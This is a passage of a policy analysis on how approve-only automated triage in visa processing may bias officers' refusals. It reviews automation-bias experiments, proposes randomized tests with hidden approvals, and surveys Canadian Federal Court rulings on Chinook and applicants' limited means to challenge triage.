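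Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians the message "the model defers to you", which is closer to a non-approval. But the message was neutral by design, because the AI might have withheld a prediction of either disease or health. An approve-only tool withholds only approvals, so a missing approval is easier to read as a sign against the application.

Some findings about explicit advice probably also apply to a missing automatic approval. If officials mainly trust advice that fits their own view, a non-approval should have little effect on an officer who already finds an application convincing and the most effect on one who has doubts, because it seems to confirm them. If those doubts rest on a stereotype, the non-approval could give the officer an apparently neutral reason to act on them. The harm would then fall mostly on applicants whom officers already tend to distrust, and it might not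 show up in an average over the whole queue.

A missing automatic approval could have a smaller or larger effect than explicit advice, so the effect sizes measured with explicit advice can't be applied to it. An officer may ignore a missing approval because nobody has recommended anything. It may also influence her more than a recommendation would, because she can notice when she disagrees with a recommendation but doesn't guard against something she doesn't recognise as advice.

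To measure the effect directly, a department could mix some files that the tool had approved into the manual queue and ask officers to assess every file in full. Only half the officers would see the tool's result for each file. Any difference in how often the two groups refused the non-approved files would come from knowing the result. A third group, given only non-approved files without being told so, would show how the mix of files alone affects refusals.

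The experiment would need many files. Suppose officers refuse 38% of non-approved files when they don't know the tool's result and 40% when they do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 9,300 non-approved files in each group, even if every decision were independent. With 294 decisions, as in the Dutch police study, they could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 16 percentage points. In Canada's pilot, officers received about 105,000 files, more than enough for all three groups.

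## Tests of training and screen design

To stop officials from reading a missing approval as advice to refuse, an authority can train them, make them answerable for their decisions, or change what their screens show. Researchers have tested versions of most of these remedies, mainly on students and online volunteers who received explicit advice that was sometimes wrong. If a remedy doesn't make people question plainly wrong advice, an authority has little reason to expect it to work against an unintended hint.

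### Warnings and experience

The cheapest remedy is to warn people that the tool makes mistakes, in the hope that they will check it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants sorted pictures of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased by which of two cell colours was more common. A simulated AI labelled each of the 60 samples and mislabelled all 10 samples of one kind.

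In the first experiment, the researchers told some students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and told the rest nothing about its accuracy. On the ten samples where the AI was wrong, the students told "20% wrong" made errors 13% of the time, compared with 20% for those told "80% correct" and 29% for those told nothing. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group, but only in the second half of the ten samples. The difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that the wording matters.

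The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warning cut errors from about 30% to 17% in one experiment, but only from 35% to 32% in the other, a difference that was not significant. People who did the same task without the AI made errors 4% of the time.

In the first experiment, the uninformed students followed the AI's wrong advice most often, yet they estimated its error rate more accurately (22%, against a true rate of 17%) than the students who had been given a figure. Knowing roughly how often a tool fails evidently does not stop people from following its wrong advice.

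Skitka tried more specific training in her cockpit simulator, with 144 students working alone or in pairs. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and another that they must. A third group also learned about automation bias, the two kinds of error it causes and how to avoid them. The groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of six wrong instructions, and only the third group's improvement was significant. Displaying the word "Verify" with each instruction made no difference. None of the training reduced omission errors.

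The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Skitka's results are consistent with this if "prevented" means eliminated. The most effective training she tested cut one kind of error by a third, but the students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

A warning that the tool makes mistakes could also fail with an approve-only tool, because officers would take it to mean wrong approvals. The tool made no mistake when it left the file of the woman travelling with her son for an officer to decide. Officers who heard the warning might check approvals more strictly and still treat the missing approval as a reason to refuse her.

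Letting people experience a tool's failures in training may work better than telling them about failures. In an experiment by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid miss faults, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had seen it miss faults later relied less blindly on the alarms and made fewer omission errors, which Skitka's instructions had not achieved. But they trusted the aid's diagnoses as much as the others did and made as many commission errors. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest reduction in commission errors. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of AI in recruitment, reports that people in several process-control experiments relied less on an aid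 after experiencing its errors in training. It cites Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, among others.

If experience protects people mainly against the kind of failure they have met, visa officers need practice with eligible applicants whom the tool did not approve. A trainer could give new officers 30 old files from the manual queue, have them decide each one, and then show them the original decisions. On the assumptions of the earlier worked example, about 21 of the 30 applicants would be eligible. At Croydon's old rate of 12 minutes for an amber file, the exercise would take six hours. The files should date from before the tool came into use, because later decisions may contain the mistake that the training is meant to correct. This proposal is based on the process-control results, and a department would have to test it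 on officers.

### Making officials answerable

People who expect to justify a decision have a reason to check it. According to *Check the box!*, Skitka and her co-authors found in 2000 that holding people accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions reduced automation bias in a flight simulator. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students identifying targets in simulated combat. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

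Other results are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots had no significant effect, although pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors. In the recruitment experiment in *Check the box!*, people checked more when told about possible system errors, but not when told that they were responsible for the decision.

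One explanation is that pilots are already responsible for an aircraft, so a reminder from an experimenter adds little, whereas students in a laboratory have nothing else at stake. Visa officers sign their decisions, so they are more like the pilots. The pilots who felt accountable may also have been more careful people, in which case a department could not produce the same result by telling its officers that they are responsible.

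The greater difficulty is deciding what officers should be held accountable for, since a visa department learns of some wrong approvals but hardly ever of a wrong refusal. If officers are held accountable only for mistakes that are discovered, they can protect themselves by refusing applications. To hold them accountable for wrong refusals too, managers would have to give a random sample of refused files to a second officer, who would decide them without seeing the first decision.

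The second officer would have to work separately from the first. In Skitka's flight simulator study, pairs who shared a screen made as many errors as people working alone. The co-pilots were also busy with 75 multiplication problems, but second reviewers in a visa office are usually busy too.

### Deciding before seeing the output

People may stay close to the first answer they see, even when they have evidence of their own. A screen can counter this by asking for the official's judgement before it shows the tool's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested this order with 150 people recruited in Spain. Participants read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system also rated each case, and in one case its rating contradicted the statements. In that case,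 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after.

The advantage did not last once the people who had judged first saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or change it. Only 43.2% of them then gave the right answer, not significantly more than the 34.2% among people who had seen the AI's rating from the start. At least 17 of the 74 people who judged first must have abandoned a correct judgement. Only 10 adopted the AI's answer, while 32 settled on "medium". In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, the order again made no significant difference to accuracy once everyone had seen the AI's ratings.

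A visa officer must approve or refuse, with no "medium" option, even if the tool's result makes her less confident. Recording her first judgement therefore protects the applicant only if that judgement has some influence on the final decision. A department could let her change it only if she names a fact in the file that she had overlooked. Agudo and colleagues suggest using the AI to give a second opinion and having another person or a committee examine disagreements.

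The evidence on judging a case before seeing the tool's assessment is mixed. Agudo and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen on release before trial, in which people were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's assessment. But judging first can reduce accuracy when the tool is right. In the first Spanish experiment, 63.2% of people who saw the AI's rating first were correct on both cases that the AI had rated correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. The second experiment found no significant difference.

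Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared this order with two gentler interruptions. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. One screen asked for an answer before showing the AI's advice, another made people wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked a button. Two comparison screens displayed the advice at once, with an explanation.

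When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time on screens that showed its advice immediately and 48% of the time on screens that interrupted them. People named the right ingredient in 8% of these cases with immediate advice, 27% with an interruption and 49% with no AI, so the interruptions restored less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. The three interruptions did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives a department no basis for choosing among them.

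Participants found the interrupting screens more complex, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more from them. When the AI was wrong, this group's share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11%, while the rise among the others, from 3% to about 6%, was not significant. A 30-second wait on each of the 105,000 files in Canada's manual queue would total 875 hours.

Neither remedy suits a non-approval well, because an officer who has to assess eligibility can already tell that the tool did not approve the file. The screen could hide a bin or a complexity label until she records her decision, but if she can decide without that information, the department might as well not show it.

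### Neutral labels and hidden results

IRCC and the Home Office both prefer complexity labels to risk colours. The experiments above are only a loose guide to how much such wording matters. "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not produce significantly different results, and the word "Verify" had no effect in the cockpit simulator. *Check the box!* cites a review which found that the position of a recommendation on the screen can affect automation bias, so a small label in a corner may do less harm than a large one at the top, whatever it says. A department could test this by randomly assigning officers a prominent label, a small one or none, and comparing their refusal rates on similar files.

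Explanations have a disappointing record too. People using Buçinca's immediate screens followed 64% of the wrong advice even though it came with an explanation, and Vicente and Matute cite a large review which found that explanations did not significantly change the joint performance of people and AI. These findings are a reason to be cautious about adding a line to a file to explain why it is in the manual queue. But the explanations in those experiments supported a recommendation, while this line would give the officer a reason not to infer anything from the result, so a department would need to test it separately.

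The evidence for hiding the result is stronger. In both sets of experiments, people who never saw the wrong advice did far better than those who saw it with a warning or an interruption. These comparisons overstate the benefit of hiding the result because they cover only cases where the advice was wrong. Across all the questions about meals, people without the AI named the right ingredient 42% of the time, while those with it did so 56% or 57% of the time. An officer loses less by not seeing a triage bin than these people did by not having the AI, unless the bin reflects information missing from the file, as the Home Office's fraud matches can.

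The benefit of hiding the result may also take time to appear. Vicente and Matute switched the AI off in the last part of their experiments. In the third experiment, people who had used it without a warning still made errors on 24% of the samples it used to get wrong, compared with 6% among people who had never used it. Officers who have seen the bins for years may likewise remember which kinds of applicant used to land in the "complex" one. In the same experiment, the rate among people who had been warned was 15%, not significantly different from the 6%. Training could therefore help most when combined with hiding the result, although it did little while people could still see the advice.

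### What override rates leave out

A department that changes its training or screens needs to know whether officers then decide differently. The override rate, the obvious measure, leaves out refusals that follow a non-approval, as IRCC's override log does.

Even for tools that do make recommendations, the override rate cannot show automation bias by itself. If a share $e$ of the tool's outputs is wrong, and officials reject a share $c$ of the wrong outputs and a share $w$ of the correct ones, the override rate is

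$$O = ec + (1-e)w$$

Very different offices can therefore report the same figure. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Office | Outputs that are wrong | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 100% | 0% | 5% |
| B | 20% | 25% | 0% | 5% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Officials in office A catch every mistake, those in office B let three-quarters of them through, and those in office C reject outputs at random.

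Catalonia's prison service uses a tool called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. Agudo and colleagues report that officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. These figures are not enough to establish that officials accept the tool's ratings blindly, because the 3.2% covers prisoners at every level of risk, and the tool may be right about most of those it rates as low risk. An assessment would need to include at least how often officials override its high-risk ratings.

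Even when the override rate is high, the AI may still be influencing people's decisions. In the first Spanish experiment, 125 of the 150 participants declined to adopt the AI's wrong rating when they had the chance to confirm or change it, but only 58 gave the right answer. Many of the others had moved part of the way towards the AI's rating, yet they would appear in an override log as people who had resisted it.

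A visa department has no list of correct decisions against which to count officers' mistakes, but it has a large group of applicants whom nearly every officer would approve.

### A test with hidden approvals

A department could send some of the files that the tool is ready to approve into the manual queue without marking them. In the Canadian pilot, which had 55,000 such files, 10% would be 5,500.

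Mixing them in would hardly weaken the signal to refuse, because the eligible share of the manual queue would rise only from 69.8% to 71.3%. Mixing in half of the approvable files would raise the share to 76%, but officers would have to assess 27,500 more applications. Mixing has more effect when a tool approves nearly everyone. In the earlier example of a low-risk travel authorisation, sending 10% of the approvable files to officers would raise the eligible share of their queue from 62% to 87%, but the queue would grow from 5,000 files to 14,500.

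The hidden files are more useful for measuring what officers do. The test could run as follows:

1. A computer randomly picks 11,000 files that the tool is ready to approve and divides them into two groups of 5,500.
2. One group enters the manual queue unmarked. The other goes to the same officers with a note that the tool has approved eligibility.
3. Officers assess every file in full.
4. The department compares how many applicants officers refuse in each group.
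5. Experienced officers who don't know which group a file came from, or what the first officer decided, decide the refused files again, mixed with some that the first officers approved.

If officers refused 0.5% of the marked files, as the pilot's 99.5% agreement rate suggests, they would turn down about 28 people. If they refused 4% of the unmarked files, they would turn down 220. Because the computer assigned the files at random, weaker applications could not plausibly explain a gap of more than 190 refusals. Groups of this size would also give a better than 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.5% to just 1%, if officers' decisions were independent of one another.

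The gap alone would not show which group of officers made better decisions. The missing approval, or the weaker files around it, may have led officers to refuse good applicants, or the note may have led them to overlook real problems in the marked files. The fifth step helps separate these explanations. If the experienced officers would approve most of the 220, the first officers were too harsh on the unmarked files. If they agree with most of those refusals, the tool makes more mistakes than the 99.5% figure implies, and officers miss those mistakes when they know the tool has approved a file.

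A small gap would not show that decisions in the manual queue are unaffected, because the tool approves only strong applications, which officers would probably approve even if they counted the missing approval twice. The test can reveal a serious problem cheaply. To measure the effect on borderline applicants, the department would also need the larger experiment described earlier, which hides the tool's result from randomly chosen officers.

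Officers might also recognise the hidden files because they look unusually simple. The department should tell officers that a test is under way without revealing which files belong to it. Some may then decide more carefully, which would help applicants but make the measured gap smaller than usual.

### Delay and fairness to the applicants

The applicants in the test would give up a quick eligibility decision for the benefit of others. A short delay may not matter to a tourist travelling in six months, but it could make someone miss a funeral. The department should therefore remove urgent applications before the computer draws the sample. It could also set a deadline after which the tool's approval takes effect. Officers probably take longest over files they doubt, so the department would have to report the expired files separately instead of dropping them from the results.

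Wrong refusals are a more serious risk. At a refusal rate of 4%, the test could lead to more than 190 people being refused a visa they would otherwise probably have received. The department can avoid this by holding each refusal until the experienced officers have decided the file again, and letting the tool's approval stand unless those officers independently find a reason to refuse.

At 12 minutes a file, 11,000 full assessments would also add 2,200 hours of work. IRCC could save most of that time by using the files in its daily 10% check. It could send about 5,500 approved files to officers, half with a note of the tool's approval and half without. Two groups of 2,750 would still be large enough to detect a rise in refusals from 0.5% to about 1.2%, and the test would include only applicants whose files IRCC was going to review anyway.

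## What a refused applicant in Canada can find out and prove

IRCC could compare thousands of decisions to learn whether a missing automatic approval leads officers to refuse, but a refused applicant has only her own file. If an officer refuses a visa to the woman travelling with her son, and she suspects that the missing approval counted against her, she can ask the Federal Court to review the refusal. But she would first have to find out how IRCC handled her application, and then connect that to the officer's decision.

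### The refusal letter and the officer's notes

Refusal letters are often generic. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) quotes one sent to a man who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours and had reported having 1,500 Canadian dollars for it. The officer wrote that his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". A friend posted the letter online and asked the question that the study uses as its title.

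Applicants can learn more from the notes officers keep in IRCC's case-management system. The Federal Court (2024) reproduces such notes in its judgment on Fatemah Mehrara, an Iranian who wanted to study in Canada and bring her son. The officer reasoned that taking her son weakened her ties to Iran, and that her study plan made little sense for someone who ran a business. The notes also recorded that the officer had used Chinook 3+, a version of IRCC's display tool. The entry under risk indicators was "N/A", which meant the file had none.

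Notes like these seldom mention triage. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, immigration lawyer Yameena Ansari says the records available to applicants contain no simple note of whether automated triage played a role.

If an officer refused the woman because she was ineligible, she can still work out that the tool had almost certainly not approved her eligibility. There are rare exceptions, since officers may reopen an automatic approval if they come across new information. But she can't work out why the tool passed her file on, or whether the officer held that against her.

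IRCC could answer the first of these questions. Das and colleagues report that the National Research Council's review identified the visitor-visa model as a decision tree. IRCC kept that type of model over more complex ones partly because it is easier to explain. Staff could therefore trace a single file's route. They don't tell applicants the route because IRCC keeps its triage rules and its officers' spreadsheets confidential to prevent fraud. In its impact assessment for the visitor-visa triage, IRCC also lists bias tests, audit trails and override logs, but repeatedly notes that many of these are not public.

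The officer may not know the answer either. According to the same assessment, officers don't learn the triage rules or receive any information about the system's analysis. If so, they would see less than the officers who decide work permits, whose spreadsheet includes the triage result. This keeps an officer from reading too much into the woman's triage bin, but the officer can still tell that the tool did not approve her and cannot know that her son was the only reason.

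### How applicants fill the gap

Das and colleagues compared IRCC's assessment and the National Research Council's review with applicants' posts on Reddit. In September 2025 they collected 3,227 posts from five forums about Canadian immigration. Software grouped the posts into 42 topics, and the researchers closely read the roughly 160 posts, about 5% of the collection, in the three topics specific to visitor visas.

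The people posting compared bank balances, property and travel histories to work out what officers wanted. One asked whether a US visa would speed things up. An Afghan living in Kuwait asked whether to apply alone or with a spouse and children. In the 2018 pilot, a child travelling with the applicant was enough to rule out automatic approval, but nobody outside IRCC could tell this applicant how much that mattered.

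Das and colleagues call this an epistemic asymmetry because IRCC can explain its system to reviewers, while applicants cannot make sense of their own results. They add that guesswork may tempt applicants to present themselves strategically or even misrepresent facts, which gives officers more to verify. IRCC keeps its rules secret to prevent such behaviour, but the secrecy may cause some of it.

The study is evidence of how applicants interpret the system, not of how officers decide. The researchers don't treat the posts as representative, and they could not retrieve deleted ones. People whose visas arrive quickly also have less reason to post. A post also can't show whether the tool approved the writer's eligibility. Das and colleagues analysed IRCC's assessment, which refers to complexity, but their introduction says the system sorts applications by risk level. Officers can confuse the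 two in the same way.

### What IRCC must explain

Treasury Board's Directive requires departments to give people "a meaningful explanation" of how and why a decision about them was made. For systems with a lower impact level, the department must publish a general explanation of common results, while for those with a higher level it must give the client an explanation with any decision that denies a benefit or service.

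Even the stricter form may not get the woman what she wants. IRCC can explain the officer's decision and add that the tool decided nothing about her. She could reply that the Directive also covers tools that make "a related assessment about a client", and that an account of how the officer reached the decision is incomplete if it omits the earlier sorting. That reading is reasonable, but it would get her an explanation of what the tool did, not of how the officer interpreted the result.

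The Directive also gives applicants little redress. Departments must tell clients how to challenge the administrative decision, which here means the refusal, but Ansari says applicants have no formal way to challenge a triage classification. If a department breaks the Directive, Treasury Board chooses the consequences, and the Directive provides no separate remedy for an applicant who received no explanation.

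The Government of Canada amended the Directive on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes were meant to make systems more transparent and improve testing and monitoring. The impact questionnaire now has more detailed questions and more room for explanations. This addresses a weakness that Das and colleagues found in the visitor-visa assessment, where only nine of the 65 questions about risk asked for a long answer. Better questionnaires would help the public understand a system, but they would not help an applicant find out about her own file.

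She would also struggle to argue that IRCC had no power to use the tool. IRCC relies on section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act, which, according to the department's summary, allows automated systems to make decisions or determinations, and the summary does not limit this to approvals. IRCC's promise that its tools never refuse anyone therefore appears to be a policy, which the department could change without Parliament's approval.

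### What the Federal Court has decided

Immigration lawyers mostly learned about Chinook through a lawsuit. Abigail Ocran, whose study permit IRCC had refused, argued that the reasons were contradictory and hardly sounded human. In *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools leads lawyers*, Mach (2026) recounts that an IRCC director responded in July 2021 with an affidavit disclosing that officers had been using Chinook since 2018 and had used it on her application.

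According to Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, IRCC wanted Ocran's case to establish that Chinook was lawful, but "that approval never came". Justice Andrew Little decided the case on Ocran's finances instead. He held that she had to show $58,000 for both years of her programme, although IRCC's guidelines asked students to prove only that they had the money for the first year and would probably have funding after that.

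An officer in Ankara refused a work permit to Majid Haghshenas, who argued that artificial intelligence, in the form of Chinook, had made the decision. In 2023 Justice Henry Brown found that an officer had made it, not software. He also held that whether a decision is reasonable does not depend on whether anyone used AI. Karas (2026), in *AI and accountability*, calls this ruling the leading authority.

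Later applicants got the same answer. In the table, the information on Raja comes from Karas and Asadi's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (2026), on Luk from Meurrens on Immigration's *Artificial Intelligence and Canadian Immigration*, and on the last two cases from Mondaq's *How to Challenge a Legal Decision Made with AI*.

| Case | Claim about software | What the judge held |
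|---|---|---|
| Raja (2023) | Chinook extracted data and generated notes too quickly for a fair assessment | The applicant had no evidence that this had affected his own case |
| Luk (2024) | Processing applications with algorithms or AI is unfair | Their use is not in itself a breach of fairness |
| Espinosa Cotacachi (2024) | The officer decided too fast and gave a whole family similar reasons | The relatives had relied on the same documents, and the rest was speculation |
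| Pjetracaj (2025) | The officer had handed the decision to Chinook | Nothing showed that the officer had used it, and such a claim needs "clear evidence" |

Applicants did better when they challenged the officer's reasons. Karas and Asadi describe two rulings from 2023 in which Justice Grammond faulted study-permit refusals that officers had prepared with Chinook. In Safarian, the standard phrases did not logically explain the refusal. In Khosravi, the officer had not properly considered the applicant's study plan. The judge accepted that a refusal may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application, but he did not find that Chinook had caused the error.

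Mehrara also won because of flaws in her officer's reasons. In October 2024 Justice Michael Battista set the refusal aside because the officer had disregarded detailed evidence about her business plans and had not explained why she would be less likely to return home if she took her son but left her spouse behind. He repeated an earlier judge's point that refusing someone for bringing a child in effect means refusing everyone who brings a family member. He dismissed the claim that Chinook had fettered the officer's discretion, calling it speculative.

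None of these accounts describes a ruling on whether an officer held a missing automatic approval against an applicant. Nearly all the disputes were about Chinook, not approve-only tools. Karas's July 2026 survey doesn't name any ruling from that year on processing software.

### Why written reasons can hide an influence

If the officer had written that bringing her son weakened the woman's ties to home, her lawyer could quote the ruling in Mehrara's case. But suppose the officer thought only that the tool approves easy cases and had not approved this one, and then wrote a paragraph about her savings. The child would still have counted against her through the missing approval, but the written reasons would not mention him, so a judge would have no statement about him to find unreasonable.

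Judges don't usually look beyond an officer's stated reasons to find out what else the officer had in mind. Justice Battista quoted an earlier ruling that reasonableness review does not extend to reasons an officer may have considered but "ultimately not advanced in the final decision". He also kept the legal presumption that officers have considered all the evidence. He had practical grounds for both. Courts could not cope if they had to examine every passing thought, and without the presumption officers would have to discuss every document.

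The rule does the most harm in close cases, which are also the cases where a double count can change the outcome. If an officer rates an applicant only 60% likely to be eligible, the file contains real weaknesses, and the officer can list them truthfully. A judge asks whether the refusal is reasonable, not whether she would have made the same decision, so that list may well be enough to uphold the refusal.

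An invented fact is much easier for an applicant to catch than a misread non-approval, because an officer who misreads a non-approval need not write anything false. According to New Canadian Media, the Toronto Star reported in March 2026 that IRCC had refused a permanent-residence applicant after a review using generative AI produced invented details of her job. She could compare those details with the documents she had sent.

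The woman could try to obtain IRCC's records through the court. Under the court's immigration rules, the department must produce all relevant documents, and relevance depends on the errors the applicant alleges. Mehrara's lawyers asked for the officer's working notes and the Chinook spreadsheet. Justice Battista held that these records were not relevant because Mehrara's main complaint was that the reasons did not fit the evidence. An applicant who wants the triage records should therefore allege from the start that triage influenced the officer, but she will have little basis for that claim until she has seen them.

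Some of the records may no longer exist. At the end of each day, IRCC deleted everything its processing technology had generated, a practice that Justice Battista said "may not reflect best practice", particularly for files with risk indicators. The triage tools may leave more records. If IRCC's audit trail lists the files a tool approved, a refused applicant could at least confirm that hers was not among them.

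The most direct way for a refused applicant to find out what influenced the decision would be to question the officer. Mehrara's lawyers cross-examined the officer in that case, who testified that she did not know what the risk indicators in Chinook were. Her answer helped the department in court, but it is worrying because, under IRCC's Playbook, officers are expected to understand precisely what a system's output means. An officer who has decided thousands of files may also not remember the applicant's, and may sincerely deny an influence she never noticed.

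Statistics would rarely settle an individual case either. Suppose an experiment proved that knowing about the non-approval raises the refusal rate from 38% to 40%, as in the earlier example. If this knowledge never turns a refusal into an approval, two of every 40 refused applicants were refused because of it, and the chance that this woman is one of them is 5%. That chance would exceed one half only if the knowledge more than doubled the refusal rate.

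### Lawyers' claims and IRCC's reply

Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed, who represented Mehrara, claims that officers are prone to automation bias. She told New Canadian Media that officers become more likely to look for reasons to refuse a file once IRCC flags it as high-risk. But she also said she had seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times among thousands of cases. Either few files are flagged or the notes seldom record it, so she can't tell from her files how officers react to a flag.

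Moayyed also says internal IRCC figures suggest that officers spend under two minutes on each temporary-residence application. If so, complex files can't be getting much longer. Even if officers spent no time on the third of files that the tool approved in the visitor-visa pilot, a two-minute average overall would leave an average of only three minutes for each of the others, a quarter of what Croydon's targets allowed for an amber file. Nobody has tested the figure in court. In Mehrara's case, the department disputed her lawyers' estimate of the time available, and the judge found that the estimate rested on untested assumptions.

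Another lawyer, Mario Bellissimo, told Daily Hive about a file in which the refusal reasons had the same timestamp as the processing of the application. He thought this raised doubts about whether anyone had properly reviewed the application. An officer might equally have read the documents first and then recorded everything in one step.

Karina Juma, a co-founder of a group that monitors immigration technology, told Mach that a tool is in effect making a recommendation if the way it sorts or presents information leads an officer to a different result. She is right about the effect on the applicant, but her argument doesn't show how often this happens, and she acknowledges that her group doesn't know everything about the tools.

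IRCC replies that a trained officer makes every refusal "after thorough review" and remains accountable for it. It told New Canadian Media that refused applicants receive written reasons and can ask the department to reconsider. Few would dispute that an officer makes the decision, since an officer who misreads a missing automatic approval as advice to refuse is still the person who refuses. The applicant wants to know whether the review was thorough, and IRCC has offered her the written reasons as a way to check.

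### Rules in the statute

In his master's thesis in law, *Fair Process*, Tao (2025) argues that courts cannot review such decisions well because they don't understand the process behind them. He recommends adding procedural protections to the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act and developing a procedural code, so that IRCC gets decisions "right the first time" instead of relying on judges to correct them. Tao is also an advocate, and he supplied a 1,105-page affidavit for Mehrara's case. Justice Battista accepted its background information but gave no weight to its legal arguments.

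Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a legal commentary on Mehrara's case, similarly concludes that judicial review is not the best way to learn about a government's internal technology, and that critics should put more effort into access-to-information requests and changes to the law. Bellissimo (2026), in *Drawing the Line*, welcomes IRCC's new AI strategy because it states publicly that the department does not automate refusals. But he warns that "policy commitments are not legislative guardrails", and calls for legal standards and independent audits with public findings.

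When the system does not approve an application automatically, such a law could require IRCC to keep the triage record until the deadline for going to court has passed, and to tell a refused applicant in broad terms why an officer had to assess her eligibility. IRCC would object that consultants could collect these explanations and reconstruct the rules. That is a serious objection to disclosing exact thresholds, but a weak one to telling a mother that her file went to an officer because of her son, since McEvenue and Mann made that example public in 2021.

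Even with the full triage record, the applicant could not prove how the officer interpreted it. An audit, unlike her lawsuit, could compare refusal rates across the whole queue and detect that two in every hundred applicants were wrongly refused, without having to identify them.
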